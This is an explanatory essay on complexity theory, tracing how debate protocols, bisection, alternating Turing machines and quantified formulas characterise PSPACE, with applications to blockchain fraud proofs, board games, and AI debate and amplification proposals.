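At each level it has started but not finished, the machine must store the midpoint it is trying and one bit to show which half it is checking. With 100-bit configurations, this is 101 bits on each of 100 levels, or 10,100 bits in total. This is exactly the length of the transcript, because at any moment the machine's memory holds the moves of the one debate it is examining.

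The search is very slow. At each level it tries up to 2^100 midpoints and checks two halves for each, so the number of single-step checks at the bottom can reach 2^10,100, which has 3,041 digits. This is also the number of possible debates. The search has to explore all those branches because the machine has no way to know which midpoint is right or which half is false. If Alice and Bob play optimally, they do know, and their debate follows one branch.

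When memory is plentiful there are much faster ways to do the search. The machine can write down all the configurations and the steps between them, and explore outward from C_start until it either reaches C_yes or runs out of places to go. Bun notes that this takes time 2^O(s), meaning 2 to the power of some constant times s. With s = 100, this is far less than 2^10,100 but still enormous, and the machine also needs room for up to 2^100 configurations. Savitch's procedure makes the opposite trade. (For a deterministic machine, neither is worth the trouble. One can simply run it in memory s and see what it answers.)

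The square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so nondeterministic machines with polynomial memory solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. This is why complexity theorists rarely mention a separate class NPSPACE. P versus NP is the corresponding question about time, namely whether nondeterministic machines can solve more problems in polynomial time than deterministic ones.

### Counting primes by debate

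Bisection is easier to picture with numbers than with configurations, and Irving and colleagues illustrate it by counting primes. Suppose the question is "Are there exactly 12 primes below 32?" There are 11 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31), but Alice has to argue that there are 12.

In each round she says how many primes lie in each half of the current range, and Bob disputes one of the halves. One possible debate goes like this:

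| Range | Actual number of primes | Alice's claim | Her claims for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 31 | 11 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 16 to 31 |
| 16 to 31 | 5 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 24 to 31 |
| 24 to 31 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 24 to 27 |
| 24 to 27 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 26 to 27 |
| 26 to 27 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 27 |

After five halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 27 is prime. The judge finds that 27 = 3 × 9, so Bob wins.

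Alice could instead have opened with 7 and 5, which puts the extra prime in the lower half, or with 8 and 4, which makes both halves wrong. She would still lose, because her total is one too high. If her two numbers don't add up to that total, the judge rules against her immediately. If they do, at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob disputes that one.

This is the same protocol as before, applied to a machine that goes through the numbers from 0 to 31 and keeps a running count of the primes. Its configuration after each pass through the loop is the next number to test and the count so far. It starts at (0, 0), and Alice claims that it ends at (32, 12). When she says that the lower half contains 6 primes, she is naming the midpoint (16, 6). The only difference is that a "step" is now a full primality test, which is allowed because the judge can run one in polynomial time.

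There are 2^100 numbers of up to 100 bits. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes a little over 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers. That is about 2^50 steps here, or roughly two weeks at a billion steps a second. In the debate, the judge does 100 additions and tests one number.

Counting problems like this one are all in PSPACE, but the strict inclusion that Irving and colleagues write down remains unproved. If P = PSPACE, a polynomial-time machine could solve every problem in PSPACE unaided, and counting problems would be no weaker than the rest. (Taken literally, the inclusion also compares two different kinds of thing, since #P consists of problems whose answers are numbers.)

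### Bisection in use on blockchains

Some blockchains use bisection to settle disputes about computations, with a great deal of money at stake. Computing on Ethereum, a shared ledger, is expensive because all its computers repeat every computation. Chains such as Arbitrum and Optimism therefore run transactions elsewhere and post only the result to Ethereum. If nobody objects within a set period, the result stands. If somebody objects, the two sides bisect the computation, with Ethereum as the judge.

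Arbitrum first deployed a procedure of this kind in 2020. Its replacement, BoLD, went live on Ethereum on 12 February 2025. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the original procedure with a defender, Daria, and a challenger, Charlie, who play the parts of Alice and Bob. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a page of technical documentation, a single dispute can cover up to 2^26 blocks of transactions, with up to 2^42 machine steps in each. The parties first narrow the dispute to one block, then to one batch of 2^23 steps within it, and finally to one step. A dispute over up to 2^68 steps, or about 300 billion billion, therefore takes at most 68 halvings. Ethereum executes only the final step, a single instruction in a language called WebAssembly. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), an honest party has to post around 60 transactions at most, and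 an attacker who won could steal about $10 billion in assets.

Optimism uses a similar procedure. Under the standard settings in its *Fault proofs reference*, a dispute can go 73 levels deep, and at level 30 it switches from whole blocks to the instructions inside one block. Ethereum again executes one instruction at the end.

Both systems differ from the theorem's debate in how Alice states a midpoint. The machine's memory is much too large to post on Ethereum, so the parties post a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the data. This hash is the top of a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which the top one depends on everything below it. The tree lets someone prove what is in one part of the memory without revealing the rest. Optimism's machine has room for 2^64 bytes of memory, and a party can prove what is stored at one address by supplying 60 values of 32 bytes each, less than two kilobytes in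 total.

Hashes work as long as nobody can find two different memories with the same hash. A debater with unlimited computing power could find such a pair, so hashes would not be safe in the theorem, where Alice writes out every midpoint in full.

The computation also has to be deterministic, so that everyone who runs it gets the same result. Optimism's machine derives even its clock and its "random" numbers from the count of steps executed so far.

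In Arbitrum's original procedure, the problem of careless midpoints meant that a dishonest party could back the correct result and then lose on purpose by defending it badly. Attackers could have delayed the real dispute by staging one slow defeat after another. In BoLD, each party commits at the outset to a hash of the entire history of the computation, not just its final result. Only one midpoint then fits that commitment, as Alvarez and colleagues explain. A party that starts with the correct history can't later name a wrong midpoint, and any honest party can take over the defence.

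All of this assumes that at least one honest party takes part. Alvarez and colleagues require this, and according to Arbitrum's documentation, one is enough, however many opponents there are. Without one, a false result stands by default, just as Alice would win every debate if Bob never spoke. Optimism built a program to act as the honest party, and according to Optimism's *op-challenger*, the proofs protect withdrawals only if someone answers false claims before the clock runs out. By default, new chains built with Optimism's software start with a version in which only a designated challenger may object, so users have to trust that challenger to do it.

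The honest party also needs money up front. Optimism requires a deposit with every move, to discourage frivolous ones, and the deposits grow as the dispute gets deeper. Going all the way to level 73 takes more than 300 ether, Ethereum's currency, from each side. The winners get their deposits back.

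## What is an alternating Turing machine, and why does it give exactly PSPACE?

In both the formula game and the bisection protocol, Alice makes some of the choices, Bob makes the others, and a short calculation at the end decides who wins. An alternating Turing machine is a general-purpose computer with this kind of branching built in. We can translate every debate with a fixed judge into a program for such a machine, and every such program back into a debate. So debates can settle exactly the problems that alternating machines can solve in polynomial time.

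### States that belong to Alice or to Bob

All the choices of a nondeterministic machine are of Alice's kind, since one successful run is enough. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation*, added choices of Bob's kind. In their definition, each state of the machine has one of five labels, and a configuration takes the label of its state. A configuration also has a value, which is 1 if it leads to acceptance and 0 if it leads to rejection:

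| State | Successors | Value of the configuration | In a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| existential | one or more | 1 if at least one successor has value 1 | Alice chooses |
| universal | one or more | 1 if all successors have value 1 | Bob chooses |
| negating | exactly one | the opposite of the successor's value | Alice and Bob swap sides |
| accepting | none | 1 | Alice wins |
| rejecting | none | 0 | Bob wins |

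The machine accepts its input if the starting configuration has value 1. As with a quantified formula, we compute this value by working upward from the leaves. Many steps involve no choice, so it doesn't matter whether their states are existential or universal: with only one successor, "at least one" and "all" mean the same thing.

*Lecture 35* (Minea, 2019) turns the debate about minimal formulas into a program for an alternating Turing machine. The machine uses universal states to write the shorter formula and existential states to write the assignment, and it accepts if the two formulas give different results on that assignment.

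The formula x ∨ (x ∧ y) isn't minimal, because it always has the same value as x. On the branch where the machine writes the rival formula y, the two formulas differ at x = 1, y = 0, so the branch has value 1. On the branch where it writes x, the two formulas agree on all four assignments, so all four leaves have value 0, and so does the branch. The machine rejects because the root is universal and one of its branches has value 0.

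The running time of an alternating machine is the depth of this tree, however many branches it has. If the formula is 100 bits long, the machine branches over about 2^100 shorter strings. But each path writes down only one of them, picks one assignment and evaluates two formulas, which takes polynomial time. Nobody could build a computer that runs this fast, but the machine is useful for classifying problems.

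Some branches may never end, so Chandra and colleagues give an unfinished configuration a third value, halfway between 0 and 1. A universal configuration takes the lowest value among its successors, and an existential configuration takes the highest. A universal configuration with one rejecting successor therefore has value 0 even if another successor runs forever.

Obiedkov (2025), in *Complexity Theory*, avoids the issue by requiring every path to halt within the time limit. Under the weaker definition of Chandra and colleagues, a machine accepts in time T if the configurations within T steps of the start are enough to give the starting configuration the value 1. For ordinary limits such as polynomials, the two definitions give the same classes, because one can add a clock that rejects when time runs out.

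Negating states could turn a rejection by the clock into an acceptance, so they must be removed before the clock is added. The new machine has two copies of every state and switches from one copy to the other whenever the old machine would negate. The second copy swaps "and" with "or" and "accept" with "reject". The answer stays the same because "not (A and B)" means "not A or not B", and the new machine uses no extra time or memory. From here on, no machine has negating states, and "alternating" refers to the remaining "and" and "or" states.

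### Turning a machine into a debate and back

Suppose an alternating machine accepts in time T. To turn it into a debate on a question q, start from the machine's first configuration on q and let the debaters steer:

1. At an existential configuration, Alice names the successor. At a universal configuration, Bob does.
2. They continue until the machine halts or T steps have passed.
3. The judge reruns the machine from the start, following the choices in the transcript. Alice wins if this ends in an accepting state, and otherwise Bob wins.

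Each choice takes a few bits, because the machine's rule limits how many successors a configuration can have. If the same player chooses several times in a row, dummy moves keep the turns alternating. The judge simulates a single path, so it needs about T steps. Alice has a winning strategy from a configuration exactly when its value within the time limit is 1, by the same induction as for quantified formulas.

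A debate can also be translated directly into an alternating machine, which writes Alice's first move bit by bit in existential states, then Bob's reply in universal states, and so on. When the transcript is complete, the machine runs the judge H on it without further branching. For a debate of 20 moves of 50 bits each, this takes 1,000 branching steps plus the judge's running time.

Polynomial-length debates with a polynomial-time judge therefore decide exactly the problems in AP, those that alternating machines solve in polynomial time. The remaining step is to compare AP with PSPACE.

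### The two inclusions

Chandra and colleagues relate alternating time to memory in two theorems:

If a nondeterministic machine can solve a problem with memory S ≥ n, an alternating machine can solve it in time proportional to S² (Theorem 3.1). If an alternating machine can solve a problem in time T ≥ n, a deterministic machine can solve it with memory proportional to T (Theorem 3.2).

The proof of Theorem 3.1 uses an alternating machine to carry out the bisection argument. In each round, the machine writes a midpoint in existential states, which takes about S steps, and picks one half in a universal state. There are about S rounds, so the total is about S² steps.

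The machine may not be able to compute S in advance, so Chandra and colleagues let it guess S in existential states. In a debate, this means that Alice starts by stating how much memory the computation needs. She can't gain by lying. If she understates the amount, she has to defend a path that doesn't fit in that much memory. Overstating it makes the debate longer but can't turn a false claim about where the computation ends into a true one.

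The proof of Theorem 3.2 uses a deterministic machine that searches the tree depth first, as it would to evaluate a quantified formula. The machine could store every configuration between the root and its current position. With T steps and configurations of up to T cells, this takes up to T² cells, or a million when T is 1,000. That is good enough for PSPACE, but Minea describes a method that uses less space. The machine stores only the current configuration and a list of the choices that led to it. If each configuration has at most two successors, the list for 1,000 steps takes 1,000 bits. To back up, the machine deletes the last choice and reruns the computation from the root. As with quantified formulas, it needs no separate record of the branches it has finished.

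Together, the two theorems imply AP = PSPACE. They also give another proof of Savitch's theorem, because any problem solvable nondeterministically with memory S can be solved in alternating time of order S², and therefore deterministically with memory of order S².

The walk is slow because it may visit 2^T leaves or more. In November 2026, faster methods appeared for the special case where every state is existential. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) proves that a deterministic machine can simulate T nondeterministic steps in time 2^O(T/√log T). This settles Richard Lipton's conjecture that time 2^(εT) is enough for every ε > 0.

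They cut the computation into blocks of steps and try every possible pattern of head movement between blocks. For each pattern, they use the algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis to test whether the blocks fit together. Ben Daniel's work also reduced the memory needed in this case, from T to T/√log T.

Strassle and Subercaseaux can count how many paths accept. As with quantified formulas, that count isn't enough to determine whether the machine accepts if it also has universal states.

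### The limit on what debates can settle

Irving and colleagues headed a section of their 2018 debate paper "DEBATE = PSPACE", but their theorem there shows only that debates can settle every problem in PSPACE. Equality also requires that debates settle no problem outside PSPACE. This follows from Theorem 3.2, because any debate of polynomial length with a deterministic polynomial-time judge translates into an alternating machine that runs in polynomial time.

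This limit doesn't depend on how clever the debaters are. The judge and the question determine the tree, which determines whether Alice or Bob has a winning strategy. More computing power may help them find the winning moves, but it can't change the tree.

Letting the judge run for exponential time on each transcript wouldn't raise the limit above PSPACE either, as long as the judge uses only polynomial memory. The depth-first walk runs the judge at every leaf and reuses the same memory each time, so the judge's running time doesn't affect how much memory the walk needs.

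The walk works only if both players see every move. It gives each position its own value, which is correct only if the player moving there can pick the best option for that exact position. If Alice could hide some of her moves, Bob would have to give the same reply in all the positions that look alike to him, so the walk could no longer evaluate them separately.

Some problems certainly lie beyond the limit. Fortnow recounts that Meyer and Stockmeyer found one in 1972. It concerns *regular expressions*, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. Their patterns could use squaring, which writes a pattern twice in a row, so seven squarings can describe a string of 128 zeros. The problem is to decide whether a given pattern matches every string, and Meyer and Stockmeyer proved that any algorithm for it needs exponential memory.

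Suppose Alice argues that a pattern matches everything. Bob would like to name a string that it doesn't match, but the shortest one can be too long to write down in the debate. No cleverer protocol gets around this. Whatever polynomial-time judge we choose, there are infinitely many patterns for which the debater with the wrong answer has a winning strategy. (If there were only finitely many, we could build the right answers for them into the judge.)

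Debates with a fixed number of moves, k, correspond to a level of the polynomial hierarchy called Σ_kP. Chandra and colleagues define a Σ_k machine as one that starts in an existential state and whose every path has at most k blocks of existential or universal steps. In polynomial time, these machines solve exactly the problems in Σ_kP. Nobody has proved that an extra move ever helps. If P = NP, all the levels equal P, and a debate with a fixed number of moves doesn't let the judge solve any problem it couldn't solve alone. Fortnow notes that if the levels together covered PSPACE, a single level would cover it, because TQBF would be in some level and every other PSPACE problem can be translated into TQBF.

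### What if the debate can go on exponentially long?

An alternating machine becomes more powerful if we limit its memory instead of its time, as we have done so far. Chandra and colleagues prove that alternating machines with memory S solve exactly the problems that deterministic machines solve in time 2^O(S), for S at least log n. Alternating machines with polynomial memory therefore solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME.

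In one direction (their Theorem 3.3), the deterministic machine can't walk through the tree, which may now be exponentially deep. But a machine with memory S has at most b^S different configurations, for some constant b, so the same ones recur. The deterministic machine therefore lists them all, marks the halting ones 1 or 0, and passes over the list repeatedly, filling in each value once the values of its successors determine it. It stops when a pass fills in nothing new, so b^S passes are enough. A configuration from which play can loop forever may never get a value, and if the starting configuration never gets one, the machine doesn't accept.

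The other direction (Theorem 3.4) is more surprising, because the computation in dispute may use exponential memory as well as exponential time. Bisection is then out of the question, since Alice couldn't write down even one midpoint. Instead, imagine the whole computation as a grid in which row t is the machine's tape after t steps. The symbol in each cell depends only on a few nearby cells in the row above, four in the encoding that Chandra and colleagues use. The debate goes like this:

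1. Alice opens by naming a cell where the accepting state appears.
2. To support a claim about a cell, she names the four symbols above it. The judge checks that the machine's rule turns these into the symbol she claimed.
3. Bob disputes one of the four. The judge remembers that claim, forgets everything else, and returns to step 2.
4. When the disputed cell is in the top row or at the edge of the grid, the judge checks it directly.

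If Alice's current claim is true, she can support it with four true ones. If it is false, at least one of the four symbols she gives must be wrong, because the correct four would have produced the correct symbol. Bob disputes a wrong symbol each time and eventually wins at the top row. The judge keeps no record, so Alice can contradict her earlier claims without penalty, but this doesn't help her because she must still support each false claim with at least one false claim about the row above.

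For a run of 2^100 steps, the judge has to store only a row number, a column number and one symbol, which take a little over 200 bits, but the debate can last 2^100 rounds.

Chandra and colleagues summarize all this by saying that the chain of deterministic classes "shifts by exactly one level when alternation is introduced". For debates, we can picture a judge who can reread the question but hears each move only once and keeps notes:

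| Length of the debate | Size of the judge's notes | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| polynomial | logarithmic | P |
| polynomial | polynomial | PSPACE |
| exponential | polynomial | EXPTIME |
| exponential | exponential | EXPSPACE (exponential memory) |

*Alternation* thus also covers judges much weaker than the one in Theorem 1. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026) constructs debates for P from machines with no notes, only a fixed number of heads that move over the question. Each head's position stores about log n bits. To stop these machines from running forever, the paper doubles the number of heads and uses the extra ones as digits of a clock.

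The third row of the table covers games that can last for exponentially many moves on a board of polynomial size. Because P ≠ EXPTIME is proved, we know that debates this long can settle some problems that no polynomial-time judge can settle alone. For ordinary debates, this is believed but not proved. However, the judge of the longer debates must follow exponentially many moves. With that much time and polynomial memory, the judge could solve every problem in PSPACE without any debaters. Nobody has proved that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE, so it is not known whether the debaters let this judge solve anything more.

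If the speaker changes only polynomially often, a judge with polynomial memory can't get beyond PSPACE, even if Alice talks for exponentially long before Bob replies. A theorem of Allan Borodin's, which Chandra and colleagues include, shows that a deterministic machine can use about A·S + S² memory to simulate an alternating machine with memory S and at most A blocks of existential or universal steps. If S and A are both polynomial, so is the memory needed.

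### Games and recursion

Irving and colleagues point out that PSPACE can be defined by either adversarial games of polynomial length or recursion of polynomial depth. A recursive procedure, such as Savitch's, solves a problem by calling itself on smaller problems and combining their answers.

An alternating machine's computation can be seen as a game, in which two players choose the branches and follow one path, or as a recursion, in which nobody chooses and every branch is evaluated. In Chandra and colleagues' detailed description of the recursion, each configuration is a process that starts a new process for each of its successors, waits for them to return 1 or 0, combines the results with "and" or "or", passes the combined result to its own parent and terminates. With unlimited processors, all the branches can run at once, whereas the deterministic walk in Theorem 3.2 evaluates them one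 at a time.

The two definitions correspond to two proposals for supervising AI systems, debate and *amplification*. Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification in 2018, and Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand it better. In amplification, a person who can't answer a question splits it into subquestions. An AI system answers these, if necessary by having them split again, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the result, so that it learns to answer the original question without going through the whole tree of subquestions each time.

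Irving and colleagues divide amplification into three modules and match each with a role in a debate. The Answerer is like one debater, say Alice, and the Checker, which combines the answers, is like the judge. The Questioner, which produces the subquestions, resembles Bob, but it learns by imitating people's subquestions and not by trying to show that Alice is wrong.

This difference affects how deep the tree has to be. Suppose a person wants to find the best of a million holiday destinations and can compare two at a time. In a debate, Alice names one, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge compares them. Amplification has to combine comparisons in a tree whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations, which is about 20 levels for a million. Debate also works when finding the right subquestion is too hard for any person, because Bob finds it. According to Irving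 and colleagues, amplification loses this disadvantage if the Questioner trains as an opponent of the Answerer.

"AI safety via debate" calls the equivalence between debate and amplification "far from exact". For instance, amplification gives feedback on every step, while a debate produces a single verdict on the whole game. AP = PSPACE shows that debate with optimal players and amplification with correct answers to every subquestion can in principle solve the same problems. It doesn't show that they are equally easy to train.

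Computational power depends on the depth of the recursion as well as the length of the game. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) applies the theorem about alternating memory to language models that call themselves on subproblems and get back only the answers. The "and" and "or" steps of an alternating machine become calls and returns, and a Transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) with a constant number of layers carries out each step. With memory S for each call and no limit on how deeply the calls nest, such a system can reproduce any computation of 2^O(S) steps. Polynomial memory per call therefore gives EXPTIME, as in the third row of the table. If the calls nest only polynomially deep, the system can solve only problems in PSPACE.

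### How much time does alternation save?

Theorem 3.1 can save a great deal of time, but only when the computation's memory is small compared with its running time. Bisecting a run of t steps with memory s takes time of order s·log t, because there are log t rounds and each midpoint is s bits long. If the computation uses about as much memory as time, bisection is slower than running it directly.

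Alternation still helps a little in that case. Tompa and Dymond (1985) showed in *Speedups of deterministic machines by synchronous parallel machines* that an alternating machine can do any t-step deterministic computation in time of order t/log t. For a billion steps, log t is about 30. This small saving is enough to prove that alternation adds power, because alternating machines can solve more problems in time t than in time t/log t. They can therefore solve some problem in time t that no deterministic machine can solve in time proportional to t. The same statement for polynomial time as a whole is P ≠ PSPACE, which remains unproved.

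Williams described t/log t as the best known bound in 2025 and asked whether time t^(1−ε) is possible for some ε > 0. His own theorem comes close to answering this. It shows that t steps of computation can be done in about √(t log t) memory. Theorem 3.1 converts memory into alternating time by squaring it, which gives t log t, slightly more than t. If the memory could be reduced to t^(1/2−ε), the alternating time would be t^(1−2ε), and the answer would be yes.

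Williams notes that a yes answer would also lead to a proof that evaluating quantified Boolean formulas (TQBF) takes more than linear time. A run of an alternating machine translates into a quantified formula of roughly the same length, so a very fast way to evaluate such formulas would cancel out most of what alternation saves. Williams wrote that even a lower bound slightly above linear was still open, although TQBF is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

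## Why do quantified formulas and board games capture every PSPACE problem?

One can turn every question in every PSPACE problem into a debate over a quantified formula by writing the bisection protocol as a formula. It takes little more work to extend this result to games that people play, such as Hex, checkers and Go.

### Reductions

A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that translates each question in A into a question in B with the same answer. If A reduces to B, anyone who can solve B quickly can also solve A quickly by translating the question first. A debate for B also serves as a debate for A, because the judge can translate the question and then proceed as the judge for B would.

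A problem is *PSPACE-hard* if every problem in PSPACE reduces to it, and *PSPACE-complete* if it is also in PSPACE. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PSPACE.

The translator's time must be limited, even though PSPACE is defined by memory. With polynomial memory and unlimited time, a translator could solve the original question itself, then write down a fixed question in B already known to have the same answer. Nearly every problem in PSPACE would then count as complete, so completeness would no longer identify the hardest ones.

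Once we have one PSPACE-complete problem, we can prove that another is PSPACE-hard with a single reduction. Mennicke has a very short one from TQBF to database queries. The database contains two items, 0 and 1, and one table, which lists only the item 1. Each variable x in the formula becomes the condition "x is in the table", and the quantifiers now range over the two items. The query returns "yes" exactly when the formula is true, so answering queries in SQL, the standard database language, is PSPACE-hard. (Databases are fast anyway. The time grows roughly like the size of the database raised to the length of the query, and people ask short queries of large databases.)

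### Writing a computation as a formula

A machine can evaluate a quantified formula in polynomial memory, so TQBF is in PSPACE. We must also reduce every other PSPACE problem to TQBF. Each such problem has a machine that solves it with polynomial memory. Given an input to that machine, the reduction must produce a formula that is true exactly when the machine answers yes. The reduction can't simply run the machine, because that may take exponential time.

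The translator must first encode configurations in Boolean variables. Mennicke uses one variable for each state, one for each head position, and one for each combination of a cell and a symbol. If Bun's five-cell machine has eight states and two symbols, this takes 8 + 5 + 10 = 23 variables. In the configuration (q₇, 3, 10010), seven of them are 1: one for the state, one for the head position, and five for the cells' contents. Let s be the number of variables per configuration.

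Two small formulas compare configurations. The formula C = C′ requires all s pairs of variables to agree. The formula Step(C, C′) is true if the machine can go from C to C′ in one step. Most of Step requires every cell away from the head to keep its contents, and the rest encodes the machine's rule. For Bun's machine, one part requires that if the state is q₇ and the head is on cell 3, which holds 0, then C′ is the result of one of the two moves the machine can make there. The length of Step is proportional to s.

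Now let R_k(C, C′) be a formula for "C leads to C′ within 2^k steps". For a single step,

R₀(C, C′) = (C = C′) ∨ Step(C, C′).

The obvious way to continue is to ask for a midpoint M:

R_{k+1}(C, C′) = ∃M [R_k(C, M) ∧ R_k(M, C′)].

Here ∃M is short for s quantifiers, one for each variable in M. The definition is correct, but the formula it produces is too long to use. Each level contains two copies of the level below, so R₁₀₀ contains 2^100 copies of R₀, and no translator can write that down in polynomial time.

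Mennicke has his students find the flaw in an apparent proof that NP = PSPACE. The formula's only quantifier is "there exists", so deciding whether it is true is a SAT problem, and SAT is in NP. The flaw is the formula's length, which he has the students work out.

### One copy for both halves

Savitch's procedure avoids a similar explosion by checking one half of the computation and then reusing the same memory for the other half. A formula has no memory to reuse, but a "for all" does the same job:

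R_{k+1}(C, C′) = ∃M ∀(D, D′) ∈ {(C, M), (M, C′)} R_k(D, D′).

R_k must hold when (D, D′) is the two ends of the first half and when it is the two ends of the second half. This is equivalent to the "and" in the obvious definition, but R_k appears only once.

In the debate on this formula, Alice chooses M, and Bob then chooses (D, D′), the half to dispute. The ∀ represents Bob's choice, so the formula expresses the bisection protocol.

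The line above is still shorthand, since quantifiers in TQBF range over 0 and 1 and not over a list of pairs. In full it is

∃M ∀D ∀D′ [((D = C ∧ D′ = M) ∨ (D = M ∧ D′ = C′)) → R_k(D, D′)],

where the arrow stands for "if … then". Bob now writes two whole configurations, and nothing stops him from writing nonsense. But if his pair isn't one of the two halves, the "if" part is false, which makes the whole bracket true, and Alice wins. One can also give Bob a single bit and have Alice copy out the pair that it selects.

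Each level adds 3s variables, for M, D and D′, and some comparisons of length proportional to s. There are at most 2^s configurations, so s levels are enough, and the formula has length of order s². For s = 100 that is about 30,000 variables instead of 2^100 copies. (This counts a variable as one symbol. Writing out its index multiplies the length by about log s.)

Finally, the translator fills in C_start and C_yes and moves all the quantifiers to the front, keeping their order. The machine and the polynomial that limits its memory are the same for every question, so we can build both into the translator, which needs them to compute s. This completes the proof that TQBF is PSPACE-complete.

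Fortnow notes that Meyer and Stockmeyer's proof used the techniques of Savitch's theorem, which was then three years old. Meyer and Stockmeyer's result is the textbook theorem that Irving and colleagues cite for Theorem 1.

### Short clauses for the judge

The formula is not yet a list of clauses. The rewriting into short clauses gives each part of the formula an extra variable, which Alice fills in at the end. For a part a ∧ b, the extra variable g comes with three clauses:

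(¬g ∨ a) ∧ (¬g ∨ b) ∧ (g ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b).

All three clauses are true exactly when g equals a ∧ b. Every "or" and "not" gets similar clauses, each with at most three literals, and one last clause requires the variable for the whole formula to be 1. Alice gains nothing by giving an extra variable the wrong value, because that makes one of the clauses false. If all the values are right but the original formula is false, the last clause is false.

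The same method works for any debate with a polynomial-time judge, however complicated the judge's procedure. The lecture notes *PSPACE* use a theorem of Stephen Cook's to turn the run of a polynomial-time machine into clauses. The debaters make their usual moves, and then Alice adds a step-by-step record of what the judge would do on reading them. The new judge only has to check that record against the clauses. There may be a great many clauses, but each involves at most three bits, and checking them requires no understanding of the debate's subject.

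TQBF therefore stays PSPACE-complete when every clause has at most three literals, as Meyer and Stockmeyer also showed.

### Geography

Geography is a children's game in which players take turns naming places. Each name must begin with the last letter of the one before, nobody may repeat a name, and the first player who cannot continue loses. The notes *PSPACE* draw a small version with five places: Amherst, Texas, Tulsa, Selma and Africa.

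Suppose the game starts at Amherst and Alice moves first. If she says "Tulsa", Bob says "Africa", and she is stuck because Amherst and Africa have both been used. If she says "Texas", Bob has to say "Selma", Alice says "Africa", and Bob is stuck. So Alice can win if she looks ahead and starts with "Texas".

*Generalized Geography* is played on any network of nodes joined by one-way arrows. A marker starts on a given node, and the players take turns moving it along an arrow to a node that it hasn't visited. Whoever can't move loses. *On the Complexity of Some Two-Person Perfect-Information Games* (Schaefer, 1978) proved that deciding whether the first player has a winning strategy is PSPACE-complete.

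Generalized geography is in PSPACE because a game can't have more moves than the network has nodes. To show that it is PSPACE-hard, we build a network for each quantified formula on which the players must debate that formula. The construction below follows *GO Is Polynomial-Space Hard* (Lichtenstein and Sipser, 1980), with small differences at the end.

Each variable becomes a diamond of four nodes. Arrows lead from the top node to a left node, which stands for the value 1, and a right node, which stands for 0. Both lead to the bottom node, which leads to the top of the next diamond. It takes three moves to get from the top of one diamond to the top of the next, so if Alice picks the side in one diamond, Bob picks it in the next.

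A single node follows the last diamond and has an arrow to each clause. Each clause has an arrow to each of its literals. The literal z has an arrow back to the left side of z's diamond, and ¬z has an arrow back to the right side.

For the formula ∃x ∀y ∃z (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z), this gives 22 nodes. The game goes like this:

| Move | Player | What the player can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | choose a side of x's diamond |
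| 2, 3 | Bob, Alice | only one move available |
| 4 | Bob | choose a side of y's diamond |
| 5, 6 | Alice, Bob | only one move available |
| 7 | Alice | choose a side of z's diamond |
| 8, 9 | Bob, Alice | only one move available |
| 10 | Bob | name a clause |
| 11 | Alice | name a literal in that clause |
| 12 | Bob | move to the side of the diamond for that literal, if it is unvisited |

Suppose the players have chosen x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0. Bob names the clause ¬y ∨ ¬z, and Alice names ¬z. The arrow from ¬z leads to the right side of z's diamond, where the marker has already been, so Bob has no legal move and loses.

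Now suppose Alice mistakenly sets z = 1. Bob names the same clause, whose literals are now both false. If Alice names ¬z, the right side of z's diamond is unvisited, so Bob moves there. The only arrow out leads to the bottom of the diamond, which the marker has already visited, so Alice is stuck.

A true literal leads to a visited node and wins for Alice, and a false literal leads to an unvisited one and wins for Bob. A winning strategy for the formula therefore carries over to Geography. If Alice has one, she uses it to choose her sides of the diamonds. The formula then comes out true, so every clause contains a true literal, and she can name one whichever clause Bob picks. If Bob has one, he uses it in the diamonds, and at least one clause comes out false. He names that clause, and Alice has only false literals to choose from. One of the two players always has a winning strategy for the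 formula, so the same player wins both games.

In the last moves, the players evaluate the formula, which the formula game left to the judge. Bob picks a clause, because φ is true only if all of its clauses are true, and Alice then picks a literal in that clause, because one true literal is enough to make it true. The players and the judge only need to know where the marker has been, not what a formula is.

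The one-way arrows are essential, because if the players could move along every connection in both directions, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the winner. The algorithm looks for a largest set of connected pairs of nodes in which no node belongs to two pairs. If every largest set includes the starting node, Alice wins by always moving to the partner of the node she is on. Otherwise, Bob wins in the same way.

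### Hex and Go

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Shimon Even and Robert Tarjan proved the first PSPACE-completeness result for a game of this kind in *A Combinatorial Problem Which Is Complete in Polynomial Space* (1976). They replaced the board with an arbitrary network, on which one player tries to connect two given nodes and the other tries to prevent it. Stefan Reisch later showed that the problem remains PSPACE-complete on networks that can be drawn without crossings, as *Planar PArcK is PSPACE-complete* (2026) recounts, and he extended the result to Hex itself. It is easy to show that Hex is in PSPACE, because players never remove stones and the game is over once the board is full.

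These results concern arbitrary positions in the middle of a game. Deciding who wins from an empty Hex board is trivial, because the first player always has a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then adopt that strategy, since an extra stone is never a disadvantage. This argument doesn't show how to win.

Lichtenstein and Sipser proved that Go is PSPACE-hard by encoding Geography in a Go position. Paths can't cross on a flat board, so they first replaced every crossing in the Geography network with a small gadget that has the same effect. In the Go position, Black has almost surrounded a group of white stones large enough to decide the game. White can save the group only by breaking out through one gap and connecting to another group that Black can't capture. The gap leads into a maze of channels laid out like the network. Black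 plays Alice's part and White plays Bob's. Each has to answer the other's threats immediately, and a player who strays from the maze loses within a few moves.

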